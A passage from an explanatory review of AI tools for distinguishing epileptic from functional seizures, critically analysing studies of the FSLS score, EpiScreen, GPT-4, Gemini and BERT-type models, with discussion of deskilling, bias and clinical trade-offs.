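| Near highest | 67% | 82% | +15 |
| Intermediate (first group) | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| Intermediate (second group) | 59% | 55% | −4 |
| Average | 41% | 60% | +19 |
| Poor | 28% | 27% | −1 |

The average and near-highest groups contained 66% of the readers and were the only groups to improve significantly. Their raw gains, given above, were 19 and 15 points. The abstract instead reports 15 and 12, which come from a model that allows for differences between readers and between cases, and the discussion section uses different baselines, 44% and 70%. The modelled gains are probably fairer, but they are still uncertain. The average group's odds of a correct answer rose 2.4-fold (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 5.15), and the near-highest group's rose threefold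 (1.05 to 8.70).

A bigger worry is that Kerr and colleagues sorted readers into groups by their answers both before and after they saw the score, then used the same answers to measure each group's gain. A method that separates readers by how they respond to advice will tend to group together those who improved by luck, making their average gain look larger than it would in a new set of cases.

An earlier analysis avoids this problem because it grouped readers by their training. McFarlane, Allas and colleagues analyzed 1,057 readings from the same project in *Quantifying the Impact of Computer-aided Diagnostic Score on the Diagnosis of Functional Seizures*. With the score, readers who were not seizure specialists rose from 51.7% to 56.7%, while specialists stayed at 68%. This five-point gain is a more cautious estimate of what a hospital could expect if it gave the FSLS to its non-specialists.

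UPMC, the hospital system linked to the University of Pittsburgh, where Kerr now works, was less cautious in its publicity, announcing that the tool had improved accuracy for 66% of reviewers. That figure is the share of reviewers who belonged to groups whose average accuracy improved. The median reader saw four cases, too few to tell whether any one person had benefited. A third of the epileptologists and half of the board-certified neurologists were placed in the "average" group because they had not read enough cases to qualify for a higher one.

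### Persuaded, misled, overruled or not convinced

To see where the gains came from, Kerr and colleagues sorted the disagreements between reader and score into four outcomes.

| | Reader was wrong, score was right | Reader was right, score was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reader switched to the score's diagnosis | Persuaded | Misled |
| Reader did not switch to it | Not convinced | Overruled |

They had a fifth category, "error", for readers who were right, saw a score that agreed with them, and changed their answer anyway.

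Advice raises a reader's accuracy if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. That depends partly on the reader's judgement and partly on how many chances there are for each outcome. The FSLS alone was right in 76% of cases. If its mistakes were unrelated to the readers', someone in the average group, with 41% accuracy, would be wrong while the score was right in 59% × 76% = 45% of cases, and right while the score was wrong in 41% × 24% = 10%. For someone in the highest group, with 75% accuracy, the figures would be 19% and 18%.

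An average reader who followed the score in a random 42% of disagreements would gain about 15 points, while a top reader would gain almost nothing. The assumption that mistakes are unrelated is crude, but it predicts disagreement in 55% of cases for the average group and 37% for the highest. The study found 53% for the two lower groups in this analysis and 37% for the three higher ones.

Kerr and colleagues think that readers in the two successful groups recognised when to change their minds, but this is doubtful for the average group. Good advice raised that group's accuracy by 21 points and bad advice lowered it by 4. The score could have corrected a reader in an estimated 45% of cases and misled one in 10%, so readers accepted good advice about 47% of the time and bad advice about 40% of the time. They probably gained mainly because the score was much more accurate than they were. Copying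 it every time would have given them 76% accuracy instead of 60%.

The near-highest group is a better example of good judgement. Seeing the score changed these readers' minds, but never for the worse. Their 82% accuracy was the only result above the score's own, though the difference was not statistically significant. The group had only about 18 readers, so luck may have played a part.

The most accurate readers seldom changed their answers. The three higher groups switched in 22% of disagreements, compared with 42% in the two lower ones. Kerr told UPMC that "AI is not going to make experts any better", and UPMC explained that the tool largely replicated what experts already knew. That explanation doesn't fit well with the study's finding that agreement between the highest group and the FSLS had a kappa of only 32%. The score contained information these readers lacked, but they couldn't tell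 when to use it.

The FSLS showed readers only a diagnosis and a probability. The neurologists who used EpiScreen also saw which sentences had influenced it, and they settled at least 70% of their disagreements correctly. The cases and tools differed too much to compare the results directly, but it would be easy to show readers which answers raised or lowered the FSLS, since each answer's contribution is a number in a sum.

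### Losing skill by relying on a tool

A tool that helps doctors now could make them worse at the diagnosis over time. Kerr and colleagues distinguish "deskilling", the loss of clinical reasoning, from "misskilling", the uncritical adoption of a tool's errors. They found no misskilling, because no reader who initially disagreed with the score on more than two cases deferred to it every time.

Accuracy in the second intermediate group fell from 59% to 55%, a change well within the range of chance (p = 0.92). Kerr and colleagues suggest that these readers shifted their threshold, diagnosing functional seizures more often after seeing the score, rather than losing skill.

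A reader who sees only four cases doesn't have time to lose a skill. A Polish colonoscopy study described by The Decoder provides better evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI. In the study, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some before AI became routine at their centres and some after. The share of colonoscopies in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the drop.

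Neurologists who came to rely on the FSLS would at least have to keep asking careful questions, because the score depends on the answers. EpiScreen reads existing notes, so it wouldn't give them that practice. A hospital could test for a loss of skill by having doctors record their own diagnosis before using the tool in a sample of cases, and checking over the years whether those diagnoses get worse.

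### Sex and past trauma as inputs

The FSLS counts female sex, psychological trauma and sexual abuse as evidence of functional seizures. Kerr and colleagues worried that giving these factors too much weight could entrench unequal treatment of women and add to the stigma that victims of abuse already face.

McLoughlin, Hoeritzauer and colleagues (2023), in *Functional neurological disorder is a feminist issue*, argue that historical bias may lead doctors to diagnose functional disorders more readily in women than in men with similar symptoms, and to overlook them in men. A weight for sex could reinforce both mistakes. With the invented weights above, the woman's probability of functional seizures was 59%, but a man who gave the same answers would get 47% and the label "epilepsy".

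On the other hand, women did make up a larger share of the patients with functional seizures in the original records (73%) than of those with epilepsy (53%). All of these patients had video-EEG, so their labels should be less biased than diagnoses based on a doctor's impression. Bias could still have affected which patients doctors sent for monitoring.

Abuse also has a strong statistical link to the diagnosis. HealthDay's *Sexual assault tied to psychogenic nonepileptic seizures in women* (2020) reports that sexual assault was associated with about ten times the odds of functional seizures and explained nearly a quarter of the association between functional seizures and being female. Kerr and colleagues' work on the 2018 score found that sexual abuse counted for more than other stressors and that physical abuse added nothing. The researchers interviewed in InSight+'s *Trauma and non-epileptic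 seizures* expected a similar result but found that every kind of childhood trauma was more common in people with functional seizures, with none standing out. Many patients report no trauma, and McLoughlin and colleagues welcome the fact that international classifications no longer require it for the diagnosis.

The weight for abuse may also be too high because of how the data were collected. The FSLS was trained on old clinic notes, and the neurologists who wrote them often didn't ask about abuse. As Kerr and colleagues warned in 2018, if doctors ask only the patients they already suspect of having functional seizures, they will underestimate how common abuse is among people with epilepsy. When the researchers later asked everyone, patients in all groups reported more psychological stressors, including abuse. The score could therefore mislead doctors when a woman with epilepsy reports abuse.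 In the invented example, reporting sexual abuse would raise the probability of functional seizures from 59% to 80%.

In their 2026 paper, Kerr and colleagues reply that readers' performance did not get worse when they saw the score, so the data did not support their concern. This isn't convincing, because average accuracy could rise while accuracy for one group fell. The right test would compare errors for women and men, and for people with and without a history of abuse. In particular, it would check whether the score made readers more likely to mislabel epilepsy in women who had been abused. The researchers could also recalculate the score without these inputs. If it loses little accuracy, there is little reason to keep them.

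### Enough for a referral, not for a diagnosis

The study recruited readers through emails, talks and social media, and fewer than 1% of the people it reached took part. These volunteers are probably more interested in functional seizures than most clinicians. More than a quarter of them read only one case. Very few emergency or primary care staff joined, although they are often the first to see these patients and might have the most to gain. All the cases were adults, so the results may not apply to children.

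The team also left seizure videos out of the cases to protect patients' anonymity and attract a wider range of readers. This made the task much harder than it needs to be in a clinic. When readers in the highest group diagnosed functional seizures from a history, they were right 63% of the time, and they identified 70% of the patients who had them. Kerr and colleagues cite figures of 92% and 93% for seizure specialists who watch a video of an attack.

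They conclude that a history plus the FSLS can justify sending someone for video-EEG, but is not enough to diagnose functional seizures and shouldn't determine treatment.

Even as a guide to referral, the score would raise more false alarms in an ordinary clinic than in a monitoring unit. Kerr and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about 10% of outpatients at an epilepsy centre have functional seizures. Among 1,000 such patients, that would be about 100 people. If the other 900 had epilepsy, and the score were as accurate as it was in Los Angeles, it would flag 84 of the 100 with functional seizures and 234 of the 900 with epilepsy, so about one flag in four would be correct. According to UPMC, the team now wants to flag possible cases automatically in patients' health records. The team would have to either set a stricter cut-off and miss more functional seizures, or find monitoring beds for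 many people who turn out to have epilepsy.

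## Other AI models tested on first-visit notes, patients' words and phone videos

The FSLS and EpiScreen both learned from large numbers of patients with known diagnoses. Other researchers have tried general-purpose AI models, which were not trained for a particular diagnosis. Some gave these models patients' words or videos of seizures instead of hospital notes. A Dutch team trained simpler language models on doctors' letters about children. The patients and inputs differ too much for a direct comparison with EpiScreen, but the results give some idea of which information a model can use and how much training it needs.

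### Patients describing their own seizures

In *Can artificial intelligence diagnose seizures based on patients' descriptions?* (2025), Ford, Pevy and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, on transcripts from 41 people in Britain. Sixteen had epilepsy and 25 had functional seizures. The patients had answered eight recorded questions from a "digital doctor", a talking head on a computer screen. The median transcript was 399 words long. Three neurologists with more than 20 years' experience read the same transcripts, without knowing even the patients' age or sex.

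The team first gave GPT-4 each transcript without examples, then added one, two or three example transcripts of each condition to the prompt (the model's instructions). The table shows averages over several runs.

| | Epilepsy recognised | Functional seizures recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 40% | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-4, one example of each | 58% | 69% | 64% |
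| GPT-4, two examples of each | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-4, three examples of each | 62% | 63% | 62% |
| Three neurologists | 71% | 72% | 71% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recognition rates for epilepsy and functional seizures. Without examples, GPT-4 was right for 61% of patients, the same score it would have got by answering "functional" every time. Always giving that answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so GPT-4's 57% was only a little better than guessing.

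The neurologists did better on average, with balanced accuracies of 62%, 72% and 80%, but GPT-4 with one example roughly matched the weakest of them. There were only 41 patients, so none of these differences is very certain.

GPT-4 was right for 65% of transcripts when given one pair of examples and 62% when given three pairs, but this slight drop is probably an effect of the test. Ford and colleagues took the examples from the 18 transcripts that all three neurologists had diagnosed correctly. The published percentages fit only if the team then left the examples out of the test, which removed easy cases each time. Without examples, GPT-4 would have been right for about 60% of the 39 transcripts that remained after removing one pair, and about 57% of the 35 that remained after removing three. The gain from using examples was therefore about five points in both cases.

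On those 18 easier transcripts, GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 81% when given no examples. The neurologists scored 100% on the same 18 by definition, so this doesn't mean GPT-4 beat their 71%. On the other 23 transcripts, GPT-4 was right only about 42% of the time.

Ford and colleagues think the amount of detail explains much of the difference. The 18 transcripts had a median of 684 words, compared with 304 for the rest. That is plausible, but mistaken reference diagnoses could also have contributed. The team checked the medical records of patients from its own hospital, but patients who came through charities reported their own diagnosis. Not everyone had undergone video-EEG. If a patient's stated diagnosis was wrong, a neurologist who recognised the real condition would have been marked wrong, and the transcript would have fallen outside the 18.

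Patients can report sensations that a camera can't record, such as a strange smell or a rising feeling in the stomach before the seizure. Ford and colleagues also cite research in several languages in which linguists told the two conditions apart quite accurately from the way patients described their attacks, including how much detail they volunteered. An earlier program that measured such features of speech reached 81% accuracy on a slightly larger set of patients that overlapped with this one. But patients can't describe what happened while they were unconscious, and the digital doctor couldn't ask a follow-up question or talk to a witness. Even very experienced neurologists were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so the transcripts probably lacked facts that any reader would need.

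Ford and colleagues tried nine variations of GPT-4's instructions, such as using the term "psychogenic nonepileptic seizures" or telling the model to act as an expert in classifying seizures. Balanced accuracy stayed between 53% and 58%.

### GPT-4 and the FSLS on medical records

GPT-4 did better with a doctor's account. *Supervised machine learning compared to large language models for identifying functional seizures* (Carns, Israel and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the FSLS and with ChatGPT, which then ran on the older GPT-3.5. Kerr, who led the work on the FSLS, was on the team. The researchers wrote up 114 anonymous cases of epilepsy, functional seizures, both conditions, or other seizure-like events. They gave each language model the history first, then the EEG results, then the brain-imaging results.

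| | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| FSLS | 74% (65% to 82%) | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.92) |
| GPT-4 | 85% (77% to 91%) | 0.87 (0.79 to 0.95) |

Lenient scoring makes GPT-4's lead in accuracy look more impressive than it is. *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* (Ge, Sun and Wang, 2026), a review of 24 studies, explains that the 85% comes from a "referral-oriented" analysis. If a patient had only functional seizures and GPT-4 answered that they had epilepsy as well, the answer counted as correct because it would still prompt a doctor to investigate. That is reasonable for a tool that decides who gets video-EEG. But a doctor who believed the answer would keep the patient on epilepsy drugs, which is the mistake an accurate diagnosis should prevent.

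The AUCs are almost equal, which also suggests that GPT-4 was not much better at separating the two conditions. If the figures include the stages with EEG and imaging results, GPT-4 had information that the FSLS never uses.

A more practical problem is that the language models' diagnoses changed for 33% of patients when the team gave them the same note on different days. A changed answer can be right on at most one of the two days. Under strict scoring, a model that changes its answer for a third of patients therefore can't average more than about 83% accuracy over two runs, even if it diagnoses all the others correctly. The models' ratings of their own certainty only moderately predicted which answers would change.

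EpiScreen should give the same result every time for the same notes, because it calculates a probability from the model's raw scores rather than picking words partly at random, as a chatbot does. Researchers can reduce a chatbot's randomness by lowering a setting called "temperature". When Ford and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to zero, its answers agreed closely, though not perfectly, from run to run.

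GPT-4's tendency to diagnose epilepsy also varied widely between studies. Ge and colleagues describe two tests by another team in which GPT-4 had to decide whether patients had epilepsy. In the records of 597 emergency patients, it identified only 17.6% of those with epilepsy and correctly ruled out epilepsy in 81.4% of the others. In 37 written cases based on real patients, it identified at least 96.9% of those with epilepsy but correctly ruled it out in only 26.7% of the others. Balanced accuracy was about 50% in the first test and 62% in the second. A hospital could be badly wrong if it used either result to predict how GPT-4 would perform on its own records.

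### Letters from children's first visits

Loyens, Slinger and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model applications for early diagnosis of childhood epilepsy*, tested language models at an earlier point than EpiScreen's team did. They collected 1,561 letters about children seen at first-seizure clinics in two Dutch hospitals. From each letter, the models received only the history that the child or parents had given. The reference diagnosis was the doctors' final conclusion after up to two years of follow-up and any further tests they needed.

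The question was also different, because the models had to separate epilepsy from every other cause, such as fainting, and not just from functional seizures. About a third of the children had epilepsy, so a guess of "no epilepsy" was more likely to be right.

Neither model was a chatbot. The simpler one, naive Bayes, counts single words and pairs of words and otherwise ignores word order. In an invented example, 35% of children have epilepsy, so the odds are 35 to 65, or 0.54. If "drooled" appears in 6% of letters about epilepsy and 2% of the others, finding it multiplies the odds by 3, to 1.62, a probability of 62%. If "standing up" appears in 2% of letters about epilepsy and 8% of the others, finding that as well divides the odds by 4, and the probability falls to 29%. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, even when two words usually appear together.

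The second model, a relative of BERT, turns the whole text into a list of 768 numbers that reflect its meaning, taking word order into account. A separate program then learns which patterns of numbers go with epilepsy.

The published error rates appear to swap the two diagnoses. Loyens and colleagues report that the second model was right 92% of the time when it predicted epilepsy. But 35% of the children with a final diagnosis had epilepsy, which would be 102 of the 293 in the main test. The published counts match that number only if the cases listed as false positives are really missed epilepsy. *Language Model Applications for Early Diagnosis of Childhood Epilepsy* (2025), the preprint of the same study, supports this reading by describing the models as better at ruling epilepsy out than at finding it. The results below are corrected.

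| Children tested | Model | Epilepsy found | Other causes recognised | Accuracy | Always answering "no epilepsy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a final diagnosis | Naive Bayes | 62 of 102 (61%) | 153 of 191 (80%) | 73% | 65% |
| | BERT-type model | 40 of 102 (39%) | 176 of 191 (92%) | 74% | 65% |
| Diagnosis unclear at first visit | Naive Bayes | 60 of 97 (62%) | 173 of 219 (79%) | 74% | 69% |
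| | BERT-type model | 31 of 97 (32%) | 196 of 219 (89%) | 72% | 69% |

In the main test, the BERT-type model predicted epilepsy for 55 children and was right about 40 of them, or 73%. It missed 62 of the 102 children who had epilepsy, so a doctor who relied on it to rule out epilepsy would miss most of them. The corrected figures go against Loyens and colleagues' conclusion that the models are particularly good at identifying epilepsy.

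The second test is more useful because it covers the patients doctors would want help with, children whom the clinic couldn't diagnose at the first visit. Naive Bayes found about the same share of epilepsy cases in this group as in the main test, but its accuracy was only about four percentage points higher than if it had always answered "no epilepsy".

This test also addresses a weakness that the study shares with EpiScreen's, which is that a doctor who has diagnosed epilepsy may describe the history in words that fit it. The team removed test results, conclusions and treatment plans from the letters, but such wording could remain, and doctors reached a diagnosis at the first visit for about three quarters of the children. One of the phrases that pointed most strongly to epilepsy was "experienced seizure", which is partly a doctor's interpretation. Letters written while the doctor was still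 unsure should contain fewer such hints.

Other predictive words, such as "last days" and "her mouth", had no obvious medical meaning. Some may reflect who was speaking, since a parent who saw the attack can describe a child's mouth and the child usually can't. Others may be coincidences. Loyens and colleagues found that the models did much better on the letters they had trained on than on new ones, a sign that they had partly memorised the training letters.

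### Seizures filmed on a phone

The American guideline recommends asking patients for phone videos of their attacks, and a model that could interpret them would be useful wherever specialists are scarce. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal LLMs in Differentiating Epileptic from Non-epileptic Events* (Patel, Vallamchetla and colleagues) tested four versions of Google's Gemini, which can process video as well as text, on 24 phone videos from 15 adults at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. Video-EEG had shown that 19 of the events were epileptic and five were functional. The models received no information about the patients.

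| Model | Correct, out of 24 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "epileptic" | 19 | 79.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 54.2% |

The newer versions did better, but all four scored far below the baseline of always answering "epilepsy". Gemini 2.5 Pro made 11 errors, and only five events were functional, so it misjudged at least six of the 19 epileptic seizures. Gemini 2.0 Flash must have misjudged at least 13. Doctors who acted on these answers would have left many people with epilepsy untreated.

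The models' median confidence scores were high, at 8 to 9, but were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a doctor couldn't have used the scores to pick out the reliable answers.

The framing of the video seemed to affect accuracy greatly. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right for 90% of videos that focused on the face and upper body but only 29% of those that showed the whole body. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 80% and 36%. These percentages fit about 10 close-ups and 14 wider shots. Close-ups show the eyes and mouth more clearly, which may have helped. But some patients contributed several videos, and if most of the close-ups showed epileptic seizures, a tendency to label seizures epileptic could have produced the same gap. Patel and colleagues, who published the study in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, describe the comparisons between models as exploratory, which is appropriate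 for a sample this small.

A phone video shows movements that a patient can't remember and a witness may describe badly. It contains no medical history, and it usually misses the start of the seizure because someone has to notice the seizure and find a phone. Even so, it should contain enough information for a much better result than 54%. In the research that Kerr and colleagues cite, seizure specialists who watched a video scored above 90%.

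A study of hospital videos helps explain what went wrong. In *Automated Seizure Classification Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 90 seizures, 45 epileptic and 45 not, from 29 patients at the University of California, Los Angeles. AI models answered questions about 24 signs, such as whether the patient's arms bent or their eyes closed. A simple program then compared each seizure with the seven most similar ones from other patients and chose the more common diagnosis among them. It correctly classified 38 of the 45 epileptic seizures and 30 of the 45 others, or 68 of the 90 overall (76%).

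When epilepsy specialists marked the signs instead, the same kind of program reached an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for signs marked by AI. So the videos contained nearly all the information needed, but the AI models missed much of it. The 0.99 may be a little too high, because the specialists marked the signs while also reviewing the diagnosis, and someone who knows that a seizure is functional may be more likely to see closed eyes or pelvic thrusting.

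The team has since tested newer models on a larger collection. For *Seizure-Semiology-Suite (S3)*, Zhang, Monsoor and colleagues (2026) gathered 438 hospital videos from 116 adults and kept 82 of them for testing. Ten open models that diagnosed directly from the video were right for 46% to 74% of seizures. About 68% of the test seizures seem to have been epileptic, so nine of the ten models did worse than they would have by always answering "epilepsy".

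Most of the models improved when they also received a clinician's written description of the seizure. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 59% to 85%. This again suggests that the models were worse at detecting the signs than at interpreting them. The team gave most models only 60 still frames from each video because the models can process only a limited amount of input. For a two-minute seizure, that is one frame every two seconds, which is too few to show rapid jerking. Missing frames can't fully explain the models' errors, though, because clinicians who saw the same frames in a separate comparison still did better.

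The best published result came from a two-step method. A model fine-tuned on seizure videos checked for 20 signs, and a second program, trained on labelled cases, turned its answers into a diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues report that the method was 91% accurate, that it found 99% of the epileptic seizures and that 93% of its epilepsy labels were correct. The accuracy is hard to interpret because all three figures can be true only if about nine in ten of the seizures were epileptic, in which case always answering "epileptic" would also be about 90% accurate. Either the team used a different mix of seizures for this result or one of the figures is wrong.

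### Why training on labelled notes may beat prompting

EpiScreen provides the best evidence that fine-tuning helps. Zhou and colleagues tested the same four models with and without fine-tuning, and average AUC was about 0.10 higher with it at both hospitals.

A prompted model relies on what it learned about seizures in its original training. Ford and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had learned from written material such as forum posts, which differs from transcribed speech, and that some of this material was inaccurate. Fine-tuning trains a model on the kind of text it will later classify.

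It also learns how much weight to give each clue, for example that a patient's report of attacks during sleep is poor evidence of epilepsy. A model can learn this at least roughly from thousands of labelled notes, but not from one or two examples in a prompt.

Finally, fine-tuning teaches a model how common each diagnosis is and what threshold to use between them. GPT-4 was not fine-tuned, which may be why it missed most cases of epilepsy in one study and diagnosed it in almost every patient in another.

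But a fine-tuned model can also learn one hospital's habits, so a fairer test compares prompting with fine-tuning on the other hospital's notes. On Boston patients, the four models' average AUC was 0.784 with prompting and 0.855 after fine-tuning on Minnesota notes. On Minnesota patients, it was 0.882 with prompting and 0.976 after fine-tuning on Boston notes. Most of the gain in AUC therefore carried over between hospitals, though traces of the diagnosis in the notes could still explain part of it. The gain in accuracy carried over less reliably. In Boston, the prompted models and those fine-tuned in Minnesota both averaged 73.6% accuracy, because the fine-tuned models' cutoff between the two diagnoses was in the wrong place.

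Zhou and colleagues may also have underestimated how well prompting can work, since they gave the models a plain instruction and no examples. Dani and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on the related task of working out where in the brain a seizure began. Asking the models to reason step by step, with a clinician's reasoning as a guide, improved results most consistently, and telling them to act as a clinical expert also helped. Giving GPT-4 an expert role did not help in the transcript study, so these techniques don't carry over reliably from one task to another.

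Fine-tuning does not always work. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on seven tasks involving seizure videos. It became better at recognising signs, but in one version its accuracy at diagnosing directly from the video fell from 63% to 56%. After training on only 98 examples of which way a patient's head turned, it also lost what little ability it had to tell the direction and answered "left" every time. EpiScreen's situation was much easier, because it had a single task and thousands of notes.

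### Old models and missing tests

The general models in all these studies are generations behind the best ones of late 2026. Ford and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from April 2024 and noted that OpenAI had replaced it several times by the time their article appeared in February 2025. GPT-3.5 is even older. The Gemini versions in the phone-video study and the four open models in the EpiScreen study date from 2024 and 2025. Medical research lags behind model releases. Dani and colleagues were still reporting results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in May 2026.

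Tests of newer models on this diagnosis are hard to find. Ge and colleagues searched three research databases up to May 2026, excluding preprints and conference abstracts. They list only three studies that tested whether a general model could tell epileptic from functional seizures, and all three are described here. The studies used transcripts, medical records and phone videos.

Their review includes newer models, but on other tasks. In one study, several models, including GPT-5, used routine notes in Hebrew to vote on which of 110 Israeli patients might be suitable for epilepsy surgery. Together they found all 29 suitable patients, 13 of whom doctors had not previously considered for surgery, and correctly ruled out 96% of the others. In another study, versions of ChatGPT up to GPT-5 often left out important steps when advising on prolonged seizures. The first study shows that newer models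 can extract a great deal from ordinary clinical notes, but neither shows how well they recognise functional seizures.

GPT-4's 57% and Gemini's 54% therefore don't show that general models can't make this diagnosis. How much a newer model could improve probably depends on the input. Experienced neurologists scored only 71% on the short transcripts, so even an excellent model may not do much better than that without more information. A newer model could improve far more on video, because specialists can already see most of what they need in it.

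For hospital notes, the most useful test would be to run a current general model on the Boston patients, since other researchers can get access to their records. Researchers should run the model several times on each patient to check that its answers are stable, and count "both" as wrong when the patient has only one condition. If the model matched EpiScreen's AUC of 0.89 without fine-tuning, a hospital could skip the hardest part of adopting EpiScreen, collecting hundreds of reliable diagnoses to train or adjust it.

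## What EpiScreen could change in clinical care

Zhou and colleagues want neurologists to use EpiScreen between a patient's referral and the video-EEG. They suggest it could help a hospital decide who needs monitoring most urgently, and help neurologists find patients who may be taking antiseizure drugs they don't need. Video-EEG would still confirm the diagnosis. All of EpiScreen's results come from old records, so nobody yet knows whether using it would help patients.

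### Would it save 8 to 12 weeks?

In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues estimate that EpiScreen could shorten the delay in diagnosis by about 8 to 12 weeks, the usual wait for video-EEG at the University of Minnesota's hospitals. EpiScreen would give the neurologist a provisional label, rather than a diagnosis, at the start of that wait. The patient would gain time only if the neurologist acted on the label before the video-EEG.

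A patient EpiScreen flags could be monitored sooner if the hospital moved them up the queue, but someone else would then wait longer. Suppose a unit monitors 5 patients a week and has 50 waiting, so the average wait is 10 weeks. If EpiScreen flags a fifth of them and the unit sees those patients within a week, the others wait about 12 weeks. Reordering the queue leaves the average at 10 weeks (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 12.25 = 10). The average falls only if the unit monitors more people or if some patients no longer need the test.

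Reordering the queue could still be worthwhile if the patients with most to gain go first. These are people whose treatment would change, such as someone who takes three antiseizure drugs but whose notes suggest functional seizures. A person with epilepsy whose seizures continue despite treatment may also need an early test, because surgery or an implanted stimulator might help. EpiScreen's probability can't distinguish that person from someone whose epilepsy is well controlled, so a hospital shouldn't order its queue by the probability alone.

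Even if EpiScreen saved the full 8 to 12 weeks, that would be only 5% to 8% of the median three-year delay, most of which comes before referral for monitoring. In *Factors associated with delay to video-EEG in dissociative seizures*, Kerr, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that a quarter of 341 patients had waited ten years or more, and that those who had already tried more antiseizure drugs tended to have waited longer. EpiScreen might therefore save more time if a hospital ran it on the records of patients who had not been referred, such as everyone whose second drug had failed. Nobody has tested it on such patients, and a smaller share of them might have functional seizures, which would make its "functional" labels less reliable.

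The wait for video-EEG may also shrink. Josephson, Beniczky and colleagues (2025) write in *A call for ethical, equitable, and effective artificial intelligence to improve care*, a roadmap for the International League Against Epilepsy, that AI software for reading long EEG recordings is making video-EEG at home more practical and cheaper. A hospital that could give patients the equipment to take home within a week would have less use for a provisional label from EpiScreen.

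An earlier diagnosis also doesn't guarantee earlier treatment. Kerr, who runs a functional seizure clinic in Pittsburgh, said in the ILAE podcast *Epilepsy and functional/dissociative seizures* that the United States has only about 22 such clinics. If therapy has its own waiting list, a patient diagnosed ten weeks sooner may just start waiting for therapy sooner.

### The harm of each mistake

Missing epilepsy, a false negative, is dangerous if it leads a doctor to stop or withhold antiseizure drugs. Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy kills more than 3,000 people a year in the United States, according to *Automated epilepsy and seizure type phenotyping with pre-trained language models*. The main risk factor is convulsions that involve both sides of the body, and the risk rises with their frequency. Bertelli also lists status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that needs emergency treatment,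 among the causes of death and serious illness.

The danger is less obvious for people with subtle seizures, whose epilepsy already takes doctors a long time to recognise. Practical Neurology's *Diagnostic Delay for Focal Epilepsy Is Significantly Longer in Children and Adolescents* (2021) describes patients whose seizures at first caused no abnormal movements. The average time to diagnosis was 519 days if the seizures began in adulthood and 1,019 days if they began in childhood or adolescence. Of the younger group, 69% later had seizures with abnormal movements. Wrongly diagnosing subtle seizures as functional could lengthen this delay, and the seizures could become more dangerous in the meantime.

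Mistaking functional seizures for epilepsy, a false positive, causes harm more slowly. When attacks continue, doctors add drugs, risking toxicity and drug interactions, according to a doctor quoted by the medical news site the limbic. In *Characteristics of 698 patients with dissociative seizures*, 30% of the British adults with functional seizures reported taking antiseizure drugs.

Many patients on the waiting list already take antiseizure drugs. For them, a false positive mostly means a missed chance to correct the treatment, though it may also make the neurologist more confident in the wrong diagnosis. A false negative could lead the neurologist to stop a treatment that was working, so I would want much stronger evidence for stopping a drug than for bringing a test forward.

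Patients don't always stop taking antiseizure drugs after a correct diagnosis. Iyer, Pirnia and colleagues (2025), in *Antiseizure Medication Discontinuation Based on Level of Evidence of Co-occurring Epilepsy*, followed 460 adults with functional seizures, 285 of whom had no evidence of also having epilepsy. Of those 285, 22% had never started antiseizure drugs and another 22% stopped when they got the diagnosis. But among the 116 with records long enough to check, 56 (48%) were still taking the drugs more than two years later.

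Some of them probably had good reason, because 40 of the 56 took topiramate, which also prevents migraine, or lamotrigine, which doctors also prescribe for bipolar disorder. Iyer and colleagues conclude that stopping is probably safe for patients with no sign of epilepsy. That is plausible, but their published summary covers prescriptions and gives no figures for seizures or injuries after patients stopped the drugs.

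Neurologists would also have to decide what to tell the patient. Many people with functional seizures have heard that their EEG is normal and that it's "all in your head". Kerr told ILAE that patients who find the explanation satisfactory use less healthcare and are less likely to seek another neurologist's opinion. A neurologist who gives a functional diagnosis based on EpiScreen's label, then withdraws it after video-EEG, could lose the patient's trust. Josephson and colleagues cite evidence that the public wants medical AI to indicate risks under a clinician's supervision, but does not necessarily want it to diagnose.

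### The same label in different clinics

The meaning of a functional label depends on who comes to the clinic. In Boston, the fine-tuned Qwen model labelled about 91% of patients with epilepsy and 59% of those with functional seizures correctly. Suppose it did equally well in a clinic with 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have functional seizures:

- Of the 100 patients with functional seizures, 59 get the right label and 41 get the label "epilepsy".
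- Of the 900 patients with epilepsy, 819 get the right label and 81 get the label "functional".
- In all, 140 patients get the label "functional", and it is right for 59 of them, or 42%.

If 500 of 1,000 patients have functional seizures and the other 500 have epilepsy, the model correctly labels 295 of the patients with functional seizures and mislabels 45 of those with epilepsy as having functional seizures. The functional label is then right for 295 of 340 patients, or 87%.

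| Share of patients with functional seizures | Right "functional" labels | Wrong "functional" labels | "Functional" labels that are right | "Epilepsy" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 81 | 42% | 95% |
| 25% | 148 | 68 | 69% | 87% |
| 50% | 295 | 45 | 87% | 69% |

The first row resembles an epilepsy centre's outpatient clinic, where an earlier estimate put the share of patients with functional seizures at about 10%. The second row is closer to EpiScreen's intended patients, since *Epidemiology of Functional Seizures Among Adults Treated at a University Hospital* reports a share of 20% to 30% among people referred to monitoring units.

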